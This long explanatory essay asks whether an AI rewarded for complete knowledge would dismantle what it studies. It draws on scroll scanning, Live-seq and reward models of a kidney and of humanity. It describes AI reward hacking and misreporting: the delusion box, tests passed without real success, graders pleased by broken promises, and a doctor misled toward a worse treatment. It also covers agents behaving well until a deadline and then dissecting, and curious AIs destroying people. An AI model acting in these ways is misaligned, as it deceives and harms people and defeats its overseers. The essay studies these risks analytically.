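1. They scanned the closed scroll with X-rays at a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, in Grenoble. Each voxel was 2.4 micrometres wide.
2. A neural network picked out the surface of the wound-up papyrus. Software joined the pieces into a continuous sheet and flattened it, and people corrected the places where it had jumped from one layer to the next.
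3. A second network marked where there was probably ink. This was hard because the ink and the burnt papyrus are both mostly carbon and look nearly alike to X-rays.
4. Nine papyrologists read the result and accepted a reading only if the letters stayed the same across repeated runs and the readers agreed.

From one scroll, researchers recovered the lower parts of 22 columns of a Greek work on ethics, probably a Stoic one. In a second scroll, the scan was sharp enough to show the ink directly, and the ink's position matched the text that a contest entry had recovered by machine learning in 2023. In a third, they found the work's title and author. It is Book 8 of *On Gods*, by the Epicurean philosopher Philodemus.

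Henderson and Nicolardi's *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years* (2026) announced the first readable text from another scroll on 2 November. The text is a phrase that probably means "that which is in itself desirable". *Przełom w badaniach nad Herkulanum. Sztuczna inteligencja odczytała starożytny zwój*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that about 45 scrolls and fragments had been scanned by the summer and more than 600 were still unopened. It quotes Federica Nicolardi, the project's lead papyrologist, as saying that scholars no longer have to choose between preserving a scroll and reading it.

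That is true of reading, which requires only modest detail. Angelotti and colleagues use "complete" to mean that they examined all 860 square centimetres of the surviving writing surface, including 33 where the ink was too faint to make out. A complete model in Weisberg's sense would also have to include the chemistry of every fibre. A laboratory would still have to burn a small sample to get a radiocarbon date, for instance.

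The harmless method also relied partly on the harmful ones. The ink-detecting network first learned to recognize ink from three fragments exposed by earlier attempts to open scrolls. An infrared camera could pick up the writing on these fragments, so the team could match it to X-ray scans of them. Learning to detect ink without any opened scrolls would have been harder, though the directly visible ink in the second scroll suggests that it might eventually have been possible.

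Scanning also has limits. According to Vesuvius Challenge's *Open Problems* (2026), tightly packed fibres scatter the X-rays into a haze that later processing may never fully remove. Smaller voxels help, but going from 8 to 2 micrometres produces 64 times as much data, and scanning whole scrolls at less than 1 micrometre is not yet practical. These obstacles look mostly like engineering problems, and researchers have already overcome some of them.

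### Sampling a cell that stays alive

Biologists have made a smaller advance of the same sort. Ordinary single-cell RNA sequencing bursts the cell. In 2022, researchers at EPFL and ETH Zurich published an alternative called Live-seq, which more than four in five cells survived. A microscopic hollow probe pierces the cell and draws off about a trillionth of a litre of its contents, and the researchers sequence the RNA in that droplet.

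If a cell survives sampling, researchers can study how it behaves later, which they can't do if sampling bursts it. In one study, researchers sampled immune cells, exposed them to a bacterial toxin and watched how strongly each one reacted. The activity of one gene before the exposure partly predicted how strongly the same cell reacted.

Live-seq is still invasive, and it uses up the droplet it takes. Operators must sample cells one at a time, while the destructive method can process many thousands in a single run. The droplet contains only part of the cell's RNA, so operators typically detect around 4,000 active genes and miss many of the less active ones. A good share of samples also fail quality checks. The probe has to reach the cell, which is easy in a dish and much harder in the middle of a kidney. A researcher studying how a cell changes would accept these limits, but one who wanted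 every RNA molecule in the cell at one moment would still burst it.

### How far inference can replace measurement

If new measurements do harm, a learner could try to get more out of the data it already has. Information theory sets a limit on this called the data-processing inequality. Let $X$ be the facts about the subject, $D$ the data and $Z$ anything that a computer produces from the data alone. With $I$ for the information, in bits, that one thing carries about another:

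$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D)$$

An algorithm can make the information in data easier to use, but its output cannot contain more information about the subject than the data did.

Existing data often contains a lot of unused information. Several contestants had found the same line of PHerc. 306B, but they could not settle what came after the first eight letters. The next strokes might have been a mu, a nu, or an alpha followed by an iota, which look similar in ancient handwriting. The winning pair produced a clearer image from the existing scan, so no one had to touch the scroll again. The image made one stroke visible, and the papyrologists agreed on alpha and iota.

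A learner can also bring in knowledge from other subjects. Papyrologists restore missing letters when grammar leaves only one likely word, and they put these restorations in square brackets. They are drawing on the rest of Greek literature, which helps to the extent that this scroll resembles other texts. They can't restore a lost column of an unknown book this way, and no other copy survives of any text that scholars have so far identified at Herculaneum. The same limit applies to the fruit fly whose right optic lobe lacked a type of neuron. Anyone who had filled in that lobe from other flies would have wrongly added those neurons.

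Angelotti and colleagues took precautions against this kind of mistake. Their ink detector processes only a patch of papyrus about 0.6 mm across at a time and never learns what letters or words look like. A network with a wider view might have produced more fluent Greek, but some of it would have come from the network's training rather than the scroll.

A learner can't always tell when it has learned all it can from its data. Vesuvius Challenge notes that when ink fails to appear, it may be absent from the scan or present in a form that current methods can't detect. An agent that wrongly assumed it had exhausted the data might cut open a scroll whose text could have been recovered from the existing scan.

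### How much weight "usually" can bear

Premise 1 is too strong as a general claim, even with the word "usually" in it. It fails for stars. It also fails for computer files, which anyone can copy exactly and inspect down to the last bit. The only strict law here concerns unknown quantum states, and the disturbance it requires is usually far too small to matter to a kidney or a scroll.

The list of measurements that cause damage can also change as instruments improve. In 1990, a historian could have cited the Herculaneum scrolls as a clear example of Premise 1. Within forty years, that example no longer held for the text, because scans could reveal some of it without unrolling the scrolls. Whether an agent would wait for such improvements depends on how it values the future.

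The link holds in a narrower form. At any given time, some details of soft, opaque and irreplaceable things can be learned only by damaging them. Better tools change which details those are, but are unlikely to eliminate them all if the goal is to know every property at every level of precision. Once scanning worked, a person who wanted to read PHerc. 1667 had no further reason to harm it, but an agent that wanted to know everything about it would have gone on to study the chemistry of its fibres. It is therefore fair to say that detail "usually" requires damage when the goal is a complete model of living tissue, but not for most of the questions that people actually ask.

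## How does a reward for completeness turn into pressure to dismantle?

Suppose a kidney can be fully described by 1,000 yes-or-no facts, each worth 1 bit. An agent has learned 900 of them from harmless scans and blood tests, and it can learn the other 100 only by dismantling the kidney. No real kidney is this simple, but the invented numbers make it easy to calculate how much reward the agent would gain by dismantling the kidney and how large a penalty would prevent it.

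### A reward that keeps rising and a reward that stops

Let $K$ be the number of units the agent knows and $N$ the number there are to know. A simple completeness objective pays the fraction known. A doctor's task reward might stop rising at 800 units, if those are enough to choose the right treatment:

$$R_{\text{complete}} = \frac{K}{N} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{task}} = \frac{\min(K,\,800)}{800}$$

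With 900 units known, the completeness reward is 0.90, and dismantling the kidney raises it to 1.00. The formula doesn't include the kidney's condition, so nothing offsets the gain of 0.10, and an agent that takes the highest-scoring action will dismantle the kidney.

The task reward had already reached 1.00 at the 800th unit, so dismantling adds nothing to it. If dismantling lowers the agent's score even slightly, such as through a penalty for the electricity used to run a surgical robot, then leaving the kidney alone scores higher. If there is no penalty, the two actions tie, and the outcome depends on how the agent breaks ties. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes theoretical agents that take whichever tied action comes first in dictionary order, so they would choose "dismantle" over "leave alone". A task reward therefore removes the pressure to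 dismantle, but ruling out the act also requires a small penalty.

Now suppose the designer subtracts a penalty $c$ for dismantling. If the act would reveal $\Delta K$ new units, the agent under the completeness reward goes ahead whenever

$$\frac{\Delta K}{N} > c$$

Here the penalty must exceed 0.10 to work. At 0.06, the agent accepts the penalty and still comes out 0.04 ahead. Under the task reward, a penalty of one millionth would be enough.

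Without a penalty, even a tiny expected gain is enough for the agent to dismantle what it studies. It would do so to learn a single unit, which would raise the reward by 0.001. It would also do so for a 1% chance of learning all 100 units, since that would raise the reward by the same 0.001 on average.

The formula also gives the same reward for a record alone as for a record and a living kidney. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point about people. An AI that valued human history might keep nothing of humanity except a digital file of how everyone's atoms used to be arranged.

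### Removing what is left to know

The fraction $K/N$ can rise because $K$ goes up or because $N$ goes down. Suppose the agent burns the part of the kidney that holds the 100 unknown units, without examining it. If the reward counts only facts about what exists now, the agent knows 900 units out of 900 and scores 1.00. A careful dissection would earn the same score, but burning the tissue teaches nobody anything. Burning is also quicker, so it would score higher than dissection if the reward penalized time.

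The trick fails if the designer fixes $N$ at the 1,000 facts that described the kidney at the start. Burning the unknown part then leaves the score permanently at 0.90. But a designer who can't list those facts in advance has to score the agent's uncertainty instead. If that means uncertainty about the present state of the world, the agent can improve its score by making the world simpler.

Scott Alexander describes an extreme case in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a reply to Elon Musk's proposal to make an AI safe by making it "maximally curious". Alexander imagines trainers who reward an AI for every action that looks curious. The AI uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and passes every test of curiosity. But it has learned to pursue knowledge of the nature and position of every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful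 enough, it might destroy the solar system, because it could be certain of every fact about an empty solar system.

The example works only for an AI that scores its certainty or the fraction it knows. An AI that scored the total amount it had learned would gain very little from an empty space. The matter also has to be gone. Burning a kidney in a sealed room turns much of it into gas, whose atoms can be arranged in far more ways than the kidney's. If the score covered every atom in the room, the fire would lower it, because the agent would know less than before. A score based on certainty or the fraction known favours making things absent, still or uniform, which only sometimes means destroying them.

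Alexander adds a variant in which the AI is curious only about objects that already exist. It might forbid people to have children, since each child would add to what it has to track. The same reasoning applies to any subject that changes. If the kidney produced 50 new facts a month, the agent could keep measuring it or stop it from changing.

In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) built small agents that faced this choice. One test placed an agent in a world with two rooms, one empty and one full of moving particles. The agent could see only the area around it, and could permanently stop any particle in view by "tagging" it. Agents behaved quite differently depending on which reward they were given.

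- An agent rewarded for information gain found the particles and watched them but did not stop them.
- An agent rewarded for beliefs that were both certain and unchanging found the particles and froze them.
- An agent rewarded for unsurprising observations often hid in the empty room.

In a video game where the only actions were turning and shooting, the agent rewarded for stable beliefs reliably shot the approaching monsters, though it got no points for doing so. The agent rewarded for information gain kept a nearby monster in the centre of its view, because the monster's unpredictable movement kept supplying information. Certainty alone is the closest of these rewards to the fraction known, and an agent rewarded for it also shot monsters, but fewer.

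Rhinehart and colleagues warn that, without safeguards, agents that have their stabilising rewards and operate among living things "may learn to trap or destroy them". The exception they give is when an agent judges that cooperation would reduce its future uncertainty more. The experiments are weak evidence about what an agent would invent for itself, because the researchers wanted their agents to gain control and gave them ways to freeze and shoot things. But the experiments do show that an agent can learn to stop things from moving when its reward depends only on its own beliefs.

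Today's coding models offer a milder parallel, since they can score 100% on a measure without achieving what it was meant to measure. *SpecBench* (2026) gives models 30 programming tasks, from small file readers to operating system kernels, with one set of tests that they can see and another that they can't. Every model could pass all the visible tests on every task. Their programs often did worse on the hidden tests, and the gap grew with the complexity of the task.

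### The delusion box

An agent could also leave the world as it is and change what it sees, as a robot would if it taped a photograph over its camera. Ring and Orseau study this with an imaginary device called the *delusion box*, which sits between an agent and the world and lets the agent rewrite its own inputs. Each action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that programs the box. The box starts by passing every observation through unchanged, but the agent can program it to produce, for instance, an endless string of zeros.

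Their *prediction-seeking agent* earns a point each time it correctly predicts its next input. Their knowledge-seeking agent is the 2011 version, which tries to rule out as many explanations of the world as possible by some set time in the future. In symbols:

$$u_{\text{prediction}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the prediction was right}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad u_{\text{knowledge}} = -\rho(h)$$

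Here $h$ is everything the agent has done and observed, and $\rho(h)$ is the total probability the agent originally gave to the explanations that still fit $h$.

Suppose eight explanations of the world outside the box remain, all equally likely, and each genuine observation rules out half of those left. After three observations the agent knows which explanation is true and can predict every later observation. Until then it guesses right about half the time, so over 100 steps it can expect 98.5 correct predictions. With the box set to produce zeros, it gets all 100 right. The gain is only 1.5 correct predictions, but the agent loses nothing by using the box, so a prediction-seeking agent uses it.

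For the knowledge-seeking agent, three genuine observations narrow eight explanations to one, giving a score of −1/8. The string of zeros would look the same whichever explanation was true, so it rules out none of them, and the score stays at −1. This agent therefore scores higher by leaving the box alone and studying the world.

In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau explains that an agent can't gain knowledge by planting it in the environment, because it already knows what it planted. He adds that it is easy to misread seeking knowledge as learning to predict every possible future. An agent built on that reading might jump into a trap where it always observes the same thing whatever it does, since its predictions there would be perfect. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) reports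 a similar result in a simulation, where a program trained to avoid surprise learned to enter a dark room and lock the door.

Ring and Orseau present their results as arguments, not full proofs. They argue only that a knowledge-seeking agent that already knows how its environment works will not use the box *consistently*. They expect much the same behavior from an agent that has to learn how its environment works.

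They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI because it behaves as its designers intended. But that doesn't make it safe for whatever it studies. Its immunity to the delusion box is part of the danger to the kidney, because the agent can get the last 100 units only from the real organ, not from invented data.

When the reward reaches the agent as a signal from outside, the agent also has an incentive to fake that signal. Ring and Orseau argue that an ordinary reward-maximising agent would program the box to report the maximum reward. If it expected an average reward of 0.90 without the box, it would do this by the time it was about 91% sure that the box existed. An agent that could fake a perfect completeness score this way would not need to touch the kidney.

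### What different measures of knowledge encourage

Even without a delusion box, an agent scored on prediction can sometimes make the world itself more predictable. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example, adapted here to medicine. A doctor asks an AI to predict how well two treatments work and will choose the one with the higher predicted chance of a cure. Treatment A cures half of patients and treatment B cures a quarter. The AI's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so it does best when it is confident and right.

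If the AI is honest, the doctor chooses A, and the AI's expected score is −1, using base-2 logarithms. If it falsely says that A cures only 20% of patients, the doctor chooses B. The AI has told the truth about B, and its expected score is

$$0.25\log_2 0.25 + 0.75\log_2 0.75 \approx -0.81$$

The AI gains by steering the doctor toward the worse treatment because its failure is easier to predict. Hudson points out where this could lead: "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one".

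Rewarding the total amount learned has almost the opposite effect, because an agent can then gain by creating more to learn. *unforeseen maximum* recounts a 2009 conference exchange in which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an AI for finding ever shorter descriptions of its observations. He expected this to motivate science and art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that the AI would build devices that encrypt long, regular strings of ones and zeros and then reveal the key. An encrypted string looks random, so the AI can't find a shorter description of it. Once the AI has the key, it can describe the whole string in a few words and earns a large reward, even though the discovery is worthless.

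The table uses the kidney example again, starting with 900 units known, and compares the total learned from then on with the fraction known. It assumes that anything the agent adds to the kidney counts as part of the kidney, and that the fraction covers only what exists or what the agent has recorded.

| Action | New units learned | Fraction known |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the kidney alone | 0 | 0.90 |
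| Dismantle it and record the last 100 units | 100 | 1.00 |
| Destroy the last 100 units unread | 0 | 1.00 |
| Add 1,000 encrypted facts, then decrypt them | 1,000 | 0.95 |
| Engrave 9,000 marks of the agent's own design | 0 | 0.99 |

Orseau's remark about faking explains the last row. The agent learns nothing from marks it designed, but they make the unknown part a smaller share of the whole. An agent can therefore fake a high known fraction even where it can't fake new knowledge.

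A designer who wants the AI to "know everything about the kidney" could use any of these measures. Rewarding new knowledge protects the kidney from pointless destruction but not from dissection. Rewarding the fraction known encourages pointless destruction and dissection equally. An agent rewarded for accurate predictions may dissect the kidney if hidden details affect what it will observe, but it might do as well by keeping the kidney in a state where nothing happens.

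### What the agent has to be like

The reward leads to destruction only if the agent can dismantle the subject and knows that doing so would raise its score. A weak agent may be harmless because it never finds the high-scoring action. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives mathematical conditions under which almost any objective that judges an agent by outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. The danger in that result comes from competence, so we can learn little about a strong system from testing a weaker one with the same reward.

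The agent also needs access, which its designers can withhold. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose also withholding any reward for the effects of an AI's outputs. Their predictor learns only from a fixed set of data. If its answers change the world, the results can enter the data for a future training run, but no training step favours a predictor because its answers made the world easier to predict. It therefore gets no training reward for emptying the solar system or misleading the doctor. They prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, but it depends on assumptions about how rare such predictors are and how training selects among them.

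This design leaves open who decides which data to collect next. Bengio and colleagues put any decisions about action in separate software that people can inspect. If that software chose experiments to make the predictor's knowledge as complete as possible, the argument would apply to the combined system.

Finally, the agent has to pursue the goal the designer wrote down, and training may not produce such an agent. Alexander raises this as a second objection to Musk's plan. Trainers reward behaviour, and many different goals produce the same behaviour during training. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes several kinds of AI that could score well in training: one that pursues reward itself, one that follows a collection of habits that apply in particular situations, and one that has an almost arbitrary long-term goal.

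Some experimental evidence supports this objection. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then offered them pairs of other objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, and a simple ranking of the objects predicted about 90% of held-out preferences. The agents tended to generalise by shape more than by colour, and those trained in two stages kept some preferences from the first stage instead of pursuing only the last goal they had been trained on. An agent trained to complete its models might likewise end up pursuing something that only correlated with completeness in training, such as collecting large files.

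Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether language models tend to please whatever scores them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training and trained copies on invented documents with opposite claims about what the automated grader rewarded. A late version broke an explicit promise in order to finish the task 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

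A model with this tendency, trained to write complete descriptions, would give whatever description it expected the grader to accept as complete. If the grader could check the hidden details, the model would have a reason to dissect the kidney. Otherwise, it could score just as well with less work by inventing plausible details.

An AI also probably wouldn't come to value knowledge for its own sake unless it was trained to. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another essay on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, argues that a very capable AI would more likely work out what each piece of information was worth to its other goals. Even an AI that began with a drive like curiosity might replace it with that calculation. Such an AI would still gather a great deal of information because, as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) shows, free information never leaves an agent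 with worse options. So an AI with no completeness objective could still dismantle a kidney, but only if the details were worth more to its goals than the intact kidney and the effort of taking it apart.

Researchers can test for misplaced curiosity. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) gives models multiple-choice questions in which exploring something unknown carries a safety cost, and counts how often they choose to explore. The answers are at best indirect evidence of what a model would do if it had a laboratory.

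The objection about training weakens the prediction that a completeness objective will produce an agent that dismantles things. It is no reason to trust a task reward instead, because training may fail to instil that goal too. The objection is also much weaker against a system that picks each experiment by calculating its expected information gain, as Aslanides's maze agent did, at least approximately. Such a system doesn't have to learn the objective through training, because its designers wrote it into the procedure that chooses actions.

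## Would a learner that plans ahead keep its subject intact?

A living kidney scars, heals, ages and reacts to what its owner eats, so each month there is something to learn about it that nobody could have learned the month before. An agent that dissects it gains a lot of information at once but loses the chance to learn from later changes. If the agent counts all the information it can expect to gain over its lifetime, it may do better by leaving the kidney alone. Elon Musk has made much the same argument about humanity, which he thinks a curious AI would preserve because people are interesting to watch.

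### Why a knowledge-seeking agent avoids traps

The knowledge-seeking agent plans ahead, choosing its actions for their expected information gain. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) show in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that it avoids actions leading to traps, which are situations it can never leave and where it can learn nothing more.

The agent avoids traps because it earns reward only by reducing its uncertainty. In a trap, it would observe the same thing whichever hypothesis was true, so its uncertainty would never fall and it would earn nothing from then on.

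An agent might face a choice between two doors. One opens on a room that holds 1 bit of information and has no way out. The other opens on a corridor of four rooms with 1 bit in each. An agent that considered only its next step would be indifferent, since either door leads to 1 bit, but one that counts all the information it will gain would take the corridor to get 4 bits.

If the room with no way out now holds 10 bits, an agent that can choose only one door will choose that room. An agent that can come back does better by walking the corridor first and then locking itself in the room, for a total of 14 bits. The agent is deterred by the information it would miss outside, so a trap can still be worth entering if it provides enough information on the way in.

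A dissected kidney isn't a trap for an agent that studies the whole world, because the agent can go on to study another kidney or the stars. The 2013 result gives such an agent a reason to protect its own ability to learn, including its sensors and power supply, but not any particular thing it studies. For an agent rewarded only for what it knows about one kidney, dissection ends all learning, but that case resembles the locked room with 10 bits inside.

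### What an irreversible act gives up

Economists studied a similar choice in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and work by Claude Henry from the same year considered land that nobody can restore after developing it. Suppose a government could flood a wild valley for a dam but doesn't yet know how much people will come to value the valley. If it waits, it can still build the dam later. If it builds now and the valley turns out to be precious, it will have learned this too late to save the valley.

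The extra value of waiting is called the *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action. It depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more occurring together.

The same reasoning can lead an agent to leave a kidney intact. Suppose that dissecting the kidney would yield 1,000,000 bits. There is a 25% chance that it is a rare kind that would yield 3,000,000 bits over its lifetime if left intact, and a 75% chance that it is an ordinary one that would yield 200,000. An agent that had to decide immediately would dissect it, because it would expect only 900,000 bits from keeping it.

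If a harmless test next month will show which kind it is, the agent can wait. It will keep a rare kidney and dissect an ordinary one, for an average of

$$0.25 \times 3{,}000{,}000 + 0.75 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}500{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

The test provides less than 1 bit, but the chance to act on its result is worth half a million bits, before subtracting any loss from the month's delay. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes quasi-option value, the value of the learning that preservation makes possible, from a measure used in investment theory that gives the net value of preserving.

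Better tools can provide the same kind of benefit. The people who tried to open PHerc. 1667 in 1969 destroyed papyrus that a synchrotron could have scanned in 2026. They couldn't have known this, but an agent that expected instruments to keep improving would have a reason to leave a scroll closed.

Quasi-option value is a reason to delay, though, and an agent that delays may still destroy its subject later. In the example, the kidney has a 75% chance of being dissected a month later.

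### How long patience lasts

Let an intact kidney yield $r$ bits a month and let dissection yield $S$ bits once. The agent values a bit learned next month at $g$ times a bit learned now, where $g$, the *discount factor*, is a little below 1 for a patient agent. Dissecting now is worth $S$. Watching for a month and then dissecting is worth $r + gS$. Waiting one more month therefore pays when

$$r + gS > S, \quad\text{or}\quad r > (1-g)\,S$$

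With $g = 0.99$ and $S = 1{,}000{,}000$, the threshold is 10,000 bits a month. This agent would never destroy a kidney that yielded 12,000 new bits every month, even though the kidney's survival in itself adds nothing to the reward.

The yield will usually fall as the agent gets better at predicting what the kidney will do. The table shows what happens if the yield starts at 40,000 bits a month and halves every year.

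| Discount factor per month | Threshold (bits a month) | When the agent dissects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100,000 | At once |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | After 2 years |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | After 5.3 years |
| 0.9999 | 100 | After 8.6 years |

Each tenfold cut in $1-g$ gives the kidney only another 3.3 years. Patience prevents the dissection only if new information keeps arriving fast enough.

When an agent is learning fixed facts, such as the rules by which a kidney works, its expected gains can't add up to more than its initial uncertainty. If that is 10 million bits, there can be at most 1,000 months in which it expects to gain 10,000 bits. Orseau and colleagues show that the 2013 agent does not treat noise as information, so random fluctuations in the kidney's behaviour give it nothing more to learn. The agent would leave the kidney intact forever only if the kidney kept producing new facts that the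 agent was rewarded for learning.

Those facts must also be unavailable from dissection. If a harmless scan counts the kidney's filtering units, the agent has just learned early what dissection would have revealed later. The later dissection then yields $S - r$, and waiting is worth $r + g(S - r)$, which is less than $S$ whenever $r$ is less than $S$. So the agent waits to learn how the living kidney behaves, then dissects it to learn its structure. The MICrONS researchers likewise recorded activity in their mouse's brain before slicing it.

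A few other changes move the threshold:

- If there is a 1% chance each month that the kidney will be lost before the agent can dissect it, the threshold nearly doubles, to 19,900 bits. A frail subject gives the agent a reason to hurry.
- If better tools raise the yield of dissection by more than about 1% a month, waiting pays even when the living kidney has nothing new to show. The agent goes ahead once the improvement slows.
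- If a better tool can get the same details harmlessly, $S$ shrinks, and with it the reason to dissect.

An agent may also have a deadline, such as a planned shutdown, instead of a discount factor. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes knowledge-seeking agents that maximise the information they receive up to and including a last step. Suppose one of them has 12 months, treats a bit as equally valuable whenever it arrives, and can learn 20,000 bits a month from the intact kidney. Dissecting in month $k$ gives a total of

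$$(k-1) \times 20{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000$$

Dissecting in the first month yields 1,000,000 bits in total, dissecting in the twelfth yields 1,220,000, and never dissecting yields 240,000. The agent therefore watches for 11 months and dissects in the twelfth. It would do the same whenever dissection yielded more bits than one last month of watching. For those 11 months it behaves like an agent whose goal is to keep the kidney alive, so its owners can learn very little from its good conduct about what it will do at the end.

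### Musk's case for humanity

A human society is much more likely than a kidney to keep providing new things to learn indefinitely, because people invent things, argue, change their minds and react to whatever they learned last year. Nobody could predict the next century's music from a scan of everyone alive today, so an AI that killed everyone to make the scan would never learn what that music would have been.

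Musk's argument depends on a learner that plans ahead keeping its subject intact. His company xAI, which makes the AI model Grok, has the stated mission of understanding the universe. In a February 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, he said that an AI with this mission would have to be curious and would try to understand, among other things, where humanity will go. He argued that eliminating humanity would be "much less interesting" than watching it flourish. He also said that getting rid of people would free enough material for only a tiny number of extra robots, all identical, and that the AI would "lose the information associated with humanity".

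Musk cautioned that "these things are only probabilities" and did not claim that Grok would necessarily stick to its mission. He also did not expect people to stay in charge of something vastly more intelligent than they are. Dwarkesh Patel, one of the interviewers, objected that humans try to understand the universe without spreading chimpanzees across it. Musk answered that humans have at least set aside protected zones for chimpanzees.

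He has repeated the argument since. In July 2026 he told The Economist that if an AI is as truth-seeking and curious as possible, "I think it will foster humanity", according to a transcript by Cockatoo. In an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast in October, he suggested that a curious AI might prefer to see people keep developing and settle other planets, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026). In 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of the interview, he argues that a civilisation spread over several planets would hold far more information than a dead universe.

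In terms of the waiting condition, Musk claims that humanity's $r$ is high and that its raw material is worth little. He compares living humanity with rocks and identical robots, but he doesn't compare what an AI could learn by watching people with what it could learn by taking some of them apart.

### Dissecting some and simulating the rest

Scott Alexander made that comparison in the 2023 Astral Codex Ten essay on Musk's original plan. He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit ...". An AI that wanted to understand people might dissect a few thousand, work out the basic principles, and run simulations to learn the rest.

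A learner can destroy part of its subject and keep the rest. An AI studying humanity, for example, can preserve the species and still dissect individuals. Writing about wilderness, Hanemann (1989) warns in *Information and the concept of option value* that some conclusions about option value change when a developer can develop any amount of the land, rather than all or none of it.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the first dissection yields 1,000,000 bits, the second 1/2 as many, the third 1/3 as many, and so on, because people are much alike. Suppose also that each living person yields 5 bits a month that the AI couldn't have predicted. With a monthly discount factor of 0.99, keeping a person alive is worth 500 bits in total, so the AI would stop after dissecting about 2,000 people, when the next dissection would yield less than that.

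Alexander's AI looks for general principles. A completeness objective that covered every individual would be worse, because each individual has some details found in no other, such as the missing type of neuron in one fruit fly's right optic lobe. If those details were worth even 1,000 bits a person, the AI in this example would never reach its stopping point.

Simulations could partly substitute for the people being studied. An AI could use them to explore its theories of how people behave, but they can't contain more information about actual people than the data that went into them. An AI that wanted to know what humanity would do next would still need humanity, though one that was curious about intelligent life in general might not need it.

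### Better uses for the same matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise a different objection on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that even an AI that found humans interesting would have more interesting uses for their matter and energy. For instance, it might build other minds to study, and humans would almost certainly not be the most fascinating minds it could build.

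This adds a term to the waiting condition. If the resources that sustain the subject would yield $q$ bits a month in their best other use, waiting pays only when

$$r > (1-g)\,S + q$$

A subject yielding 12,000 bits a month was safe under the earlier threshold of 10,000, but it is no longer safe if its resources could yield 3,000 a month elsewhere. More patience shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change $q$, so a learner would still destroy a subject that is less informative than its replacement, however patient the learner is.

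Musk in effect answered that $q$ is tiny, because an AI with the resources of the solar system would learn almost nothing from a few more copies of the same robot. Patel replied that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot. The blogger Zvi's post *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* makes the same objection and adds that Musk should compare humanity with every alternative, not just with rocks.

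Musk's answer is fairly strong if the AI only wants the matter in human bodies, since there is so little of it. It is weaker if the AI wants the land, water and sunlight that people need. But an AI that already had most of the solar system might learn less from each additional planet, so it would lose little by leaving the Earth alone. Whether curiosity works this way depends on how the designer defined it.

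A digital record of humanity, or human brains preserved "in amber", as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, might be enough for an AI studying the past. An AI studying where humanity goes would need more, because a record has no future behaviour to observe. Zvi argues that "where will humanity go?" is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". Bringing that about would raise the score of an AI rewarded for certainty, but one rewarded for information gain would learn very little from an outcome it had arranged itself.

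### When the subject stops being interesting

Jürgen Schmidhuber gave an early mathematical account of curiosity when he proposed rewarding machines for finding ever shorter descriptions. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he predicted that AIs would at first be fascinated by life and the history of their own origins, and would want to understand both completely. Once they did, they would lose interest, as people do with things they understand, and turn to other AIs as the best source of new information.

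Schmidhuber nevertheless dismisses fears of a conflict between humans and AI. According to a summary of one of his later interviews on VoiceRank, he thinks superintelligent AI scientists will want to protect life because they are fascinated by where they came from. Together, his remarks imply that AIs would protect life at least until they have finished learning about it. For what comes after, he drew a comparison in BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, saying that people don't kill ants just because they are smarter than ants and mostly uninterested in them.

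Ants survive human indifference because $S$ and $q$ are both small for most of them. Few people want to dissect any given ant or need the ground it lives on. When someone does want the ground, being uninteresting does not protect the ants. Curiosity can therefore keep a subject safe while there is still much to learn from it, but after that its safety depends on nobody having another use for it.

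Alexander also expects interest to run out, and his example is more disturbing than Schmidhuber's ants. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, but once they found out, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown.

### Kept alive, but not necessarily well

An agent that keeps a subject for its information has no reason to avoid harming it. The $r$ in the waiting condition is how much the agent can learn in a month without destroying the subject, and it may learn more by experimenting than by watching. Suppose an agent learns 8,000 bits a month by only observing a kidney, and 15,000 by repeatedly cutting off part of its blood supply to see how it recovers. With a threshold of 10,000, observation alone would not stop the agent from dissecting the kidney, but the harmful experiments would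 yield enough information for the agent to keep it.

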